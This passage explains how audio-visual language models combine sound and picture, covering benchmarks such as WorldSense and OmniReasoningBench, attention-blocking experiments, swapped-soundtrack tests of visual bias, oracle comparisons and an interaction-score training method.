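*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models arrange the sequence of tokens. They divide a video into short windows of time. For each window in turn, the sequence contains the tokens for its frames, followed by those for its sound. The question comes last.

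With this order, the model can use the earlier tokens for the part of the picture that shows a dog with its mouth open when it processes the tokens for a bark, and it can use the whole clip when it processes the question.

The following table shows what reaches the language model in each design when a dog barks on the left and a cat sits silently on the right:

| Fact about the scene | Two ImageBind vectors, added | Sequences of audio and video tokens |
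|---|---|---|
| A dog and a cat are present | Usually | Yes |
| Something is barking | Usually | Yes |
| The dog is on the left | Weakly, if at all | Yes, from the positions of the image tokens |
| The dog opens its mouth as the bark starts | Mostly lost | Yes, if the model samples enough frames |
| The cat is visible but silent | Hard to recover from a sum | Yes, from the cat's image tokens and the lack of a meow |

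The last column covers only what is available. A model may still fail to use it.

#### Tracing how sound reaches the answer

Suharitdamrong and colleagues examined whether a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, uses the connections between sound and picture. They used AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option questions about people speaking in videos. One asks who speaks right before someone opens a notebook, so the model must find where the notebook opens in the picture and then identify who spoke just before that.

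Using only questions that the model had answered correctly, the researchers blocked attention between chosen sets of tokens and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, is a change of −25%.

Blocking the exchange of information between sound and picture substantially reduced performance on some tasks, including judging whether a particular person speaks after a visible event. It had little effect on tasks that the model could solve from the picture alone. The exchange happened mostly in the early and middle layers. Information from both inputs then moved to the question's tokens, and from there to the final token, which produces the answer.

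This is fairly direct evidence that the model relates sound to picture when a question requires it. But the evidence applies to the questions the model got right, and its overall accuracy was only 42.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B, an embedding model, scored 33.8% on the same benchmark in MVEB and did no better with sound than without it.

### Questions that need only one input

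MUSIC-AVQA (2022), an older test of this kind, has 45,867 questions about 9,288 one-minute videos of musical performances. In *WorldSense*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise its narrow subject and repetitive questions. Their benchmark, also called WorldSense, has 3,172 multiple-choice questions about 1,662 videos of many kinds, including sports, films and daily life.

Hong and colleagues state that every WorldSense question requires both sound and picture. Experts reviewed the questions, and vision-language models such as Qwen2-VL helped to check that pictures alone were not enough. In the researchers' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.4% with the picture alone, 34.6% with the sound alone and 48.0% with both.

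However, a model can benefit from having both inputs without combining them. Suppose a test has 50 questions that depend only on the picture and 50 that depend only on the sound. A model that answers each question from a single input could get all 100 right with both inputs, but only about 50 with either one. Gemini could have scored its 48.0% this way, because the questions it answered from the picture and those it answered from the sound could together make up as much as 69% of the test.

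A question has a single-modality shortcut if a model can answer it from one input alone. The simplest way to look for shortcuts is to remove an input and count how many questions are still answered correctly. *OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3.5-Plus, which received only the picture, with a related model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which received both picture and sound.

| Benchmark | Picture only | Sound and picture |
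|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| JointAVBench | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| WorldSense | 57.9% | 62.8% |
| OmniVideoBench | 44.9% | 53.8% |

*Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026) describes Daily-Omni as a set of 1,197 questions that emphasises the alignment of sound and picture. Yet Qwen3.5-Plus answered more than two-thirds of them without sound. Qwen3.5-Plus also scored higher on WorldSense than the 54.0% that Hong and colleagues reported for Qwen3-Omni with both inputs.

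WorldSense's original check for shortcuts relied partly on Qwen2-VL, a much weaker model that scores only 32.4% on the final benchmark. A question it couldn't answer from the picture may have been easy for a model released a year later. The two columns also come from different models, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of the value of sound.

Lucky guesses complicate these checks. *EvaOmni* (2026) tested two models with only the picture and two with only the sound, and counted the questions answered correctly in every run. With four options, two independent guesses would both be right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for one guess. According to the paper, the resulting rate should not be treated as the share of flawed questions, because it depends on the models and settings.

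AVHBench has a related problem. Its questions about whether a visible object is making a sound are meant to mislead models into reporting sounds from objects that are visible but silent. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 75.6% on these questions with sound and video, and 73.0% with the video removed. If the video were misleading the models, removing it should have raised the score. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't create enough conflict between sound and picture. Newer models might also be harder to mislead than those of 2024, so the researchers built a tougher test.

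### Swapping the soundtrack

Sound and picture usually agree in real videos, so a model can often correctly report barking from the image of a dog alone. To test whether models use the audio, Selvakumar and colleagues took 250 AudioCaps videos with their original soundtracks and created another 250 clips with soundtracks from unrelated videos. They chose the replacement soundtracks so that their descriptions differed as much as possible from those of the videos.

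The models had to describe the video and sound they were given. A language model then used reference captions to score how accurately each description reported the sounds. On 200 descriptions, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings.

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 60% with the original soundtracks and 23% with the swapped ones. One swapped clip showed a helicopter over a city, but its soundtrack was of a crying baby and a child speaking. The model's output included a child speaking, but also a helicopter whose sound was "clear and distinct".

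The researchers next examined whether the model had recognised the real sounds internally. In different layers, they converted the vector at each audio token's position to the word the model would most readily produce from it. These words captured 61.4% of the sounds in the soundtrack, compared with 75.4% for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 59.9% for VideoLLaMA 2.1, although the latter two models' descriptions of swapped clips scored only 22.1% and 34.1%.

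The gap suggests that the models recognise many sounds that they leave out of their descriptions. Its exact size is less certain because the internal measure gives credit for sounds found among many decoded words, while the score for a description also falls when the model invents a sound.

Selvakumar and colleagues found stronger evidence by blocking attention from the words of the description to the video tokens in the later layers. Qwen2.5-Omni then described swapped soundtracks much more accurately, so the model already had information about the sound, but the picture had been interfering with it. With the original soundtracks, blocking attention to the audio tokens reduced accuracy by only about 10%, probably because the model could infer the sounds from the picture.

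Suharitdamrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that blocking access to both inputs from layer 31 onwards made no difference to accuracy. They also found that a few video tokens receive heavy attention in those layers regardless of their content, so attention alone doesn't show that information is flowing. But the tasks were different. With a multiple-choice question, the model knows what to look for and can gather the evidence into the question's tokens early. When asked to describe the clip, it has no such guide and may need to return to the video as it writes each word.

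#### Where the visual bias comes from

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training dominated by images, since developers often build audio-visual models by adding sound to models that already process images. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that doesn't take in sound, the same video and the words that Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far. When Qwen2.5-Omni's next word was about a sound, that word was Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction 66% of the time and among its top three 85% of the time.

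This overlap probably exaggerates how much the description depends on vision. After "the sound of a helicopter", a model can predict "flying" without sound or picture. The researchers' own example is more telling, because the words about the child speaking, which the model could have learned only from the soundtrack, were much less predictable for Qwen2.5-VL.

Swapped soundtracks are also unusual. In most videos, it is sensible to use the picture to interpret an unclear sound, as people do. But in the scene with the silent cat, a visual bias could lead a model to infer sound from the visible animal and report a meow that never happened, or to miss a dog barking behind the camera.

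### Doing better than either input alone

Lin and colleagues designed OmniReasoningBench, released in September 2026, so that most of its 750 questions about video content would require facts from both sound and picture. In one, the model must work out the gap between a mother's birth year and the year engraved inside a ring. Someone says the mother's age aloud, while a calendar and the engraving are visible.

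In another 400 questions, the model must apply something the video teaches to a new problem, often with a new diagram. The table shows percent accuracy separately for multiple-choice questions (MC) and questions that require the model to produce its own answer.

| Model | About the video, MC | About the video, open | Beyond the video, MC | Beyond the video, open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
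| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 57.6 | 47.7 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 55.2 | 49.6 | 69.6 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Doubao-2.0-Lite | 54.7 | 47.2 | 57.2 | 40.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 42.7 | 41.9 | 60.4 | 40.7 | 46.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| OmniReasoning-30B-A3B | 48.0 | 30.1 | 58.8 | 32.7 | 42.5 |
| Kimi-K3, picture only | 21.4 | 11.7 | 50.8 | 35.3 | 26.5 |

The questions that go beyond the video are a weaker test of whether a model combines sound and picture. Kimi-K3 answered half of the multiple-choice questions of this kind without the audio, perhaps because the new diagram and general knowledge were often enough.

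*AVI-Bench* (2026) compares models with people in a pilot study of six participants, who could replay the clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed people most on AVSQA, one of the benchmark's tests of basic perception, where it scored 16.50 and they scored 90.55. This gap is weak evidence of how newer models compare with people on OmniReasoningBench, because it was the widest and Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model.

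#### The oracle comparison

Lin and colleagues tested each model on the 750 questions about videos with sound alone, with the picture alone and with both. They then calculated an oracle score, which counts a question as correct if the model answered it correctly from either input alone.

| Model | Question type | Picture | Sound | Oracle | Both inputs | Gain over the oracle, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
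| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | MC | 14.9% | 22.7% | 32.3% | 42.7% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Open | 6.9% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 41.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | MC | 22.4% | 26.1% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 9.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Open | 7.5% | 14.7% | 20.8% | 46.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | MC | 19.7% | 20.5% | 37.1% | 53.3% | 16.3 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Open | 9.1% | 12.3% | 20.3% | 46.9% | 26.7 |

This is stronger evidence of integration than a drop in accuracy when an input is missing. In the made-up test with 50 questions for each input, the oracle would also get all 100 right, so a model that never combined the inputs couldn't beat it. In the actual test, every model beat the oracle by a wide margin. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both inputs. With both, it missed 77 that it could answer from one alone.

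The comparison even favours the oracle, because it gets two chances at each question. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two random guesses include the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 25% for one. This may be why the gains are larger on open questions, where guessing rarely works.

Lin and colleagues kept a question only if a model answered it correctly with both inputs and failed with the sound alone, the picture alone or only the text. This partly built a gain over the oracle into the benchmark, though the models in the table still had to produce that gain in new runs. The result shows that current models can combine sound and picture on many questions that require it, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

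Combining two facts is also easier than grounding a sound in the right object. In the ring example, a model could extract the age from the audio and the dates from the video, then do the arithmetic without having to identify which of two similar people was speaking. Some questions may require something closer to grounding, since Lin and colleagues describe cases in which a spoken phrase identifies the object to inspect, or a visible action identifies the relevant words.

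The results from the swapped soundtracks and the oracle comparison are compatible. Selvakumar and colleagues made it easy for fairly small open models to guess the sound from the picture, and the models often did. Lin and colleagues tested more capable models on questions where such guesses usually fail.

#### Training models to combine clues

Lin and colleagues also trained a model to rely on sound and picture together. After it has written an answer, the training process measures how likely each word becomes when the model also receives a written clue about the sound, a clue about the picture, or both. The interaction score for a word is

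S = gain from both clues − gain from the sound clue − gain from the picture clue

Each gain is the increase in the logarithm of the word's probability. Suppose the probability of a word is 5% without clues, 10% with either clue and 80% with both. The gains are 0.69 for each clue and 2.77 for both, so S is 1.39. If the clues had acted independently, each doubling the probability, both together would have raised it to 20%, and S would be 0. Words that score higher than the rest of the answer are rewarded more when the answer is right and penalized less when it is wrong.

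The starting model, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 33.2% on OmniReasoningBench. Fine-tuning on 112,463 worked examples raised its accuracy to 36.1%. Further training with a similar method that lacked the interaction score raised it to 39.2%, and adding the interaction score raised it to 42.5%. The same automated process produced the training questions and the benchmark, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the benchmark's style. However, adding the interaction score also raised accuracy on OmniVideoBench, which other researchers built, from 45.4% to 50.0%.
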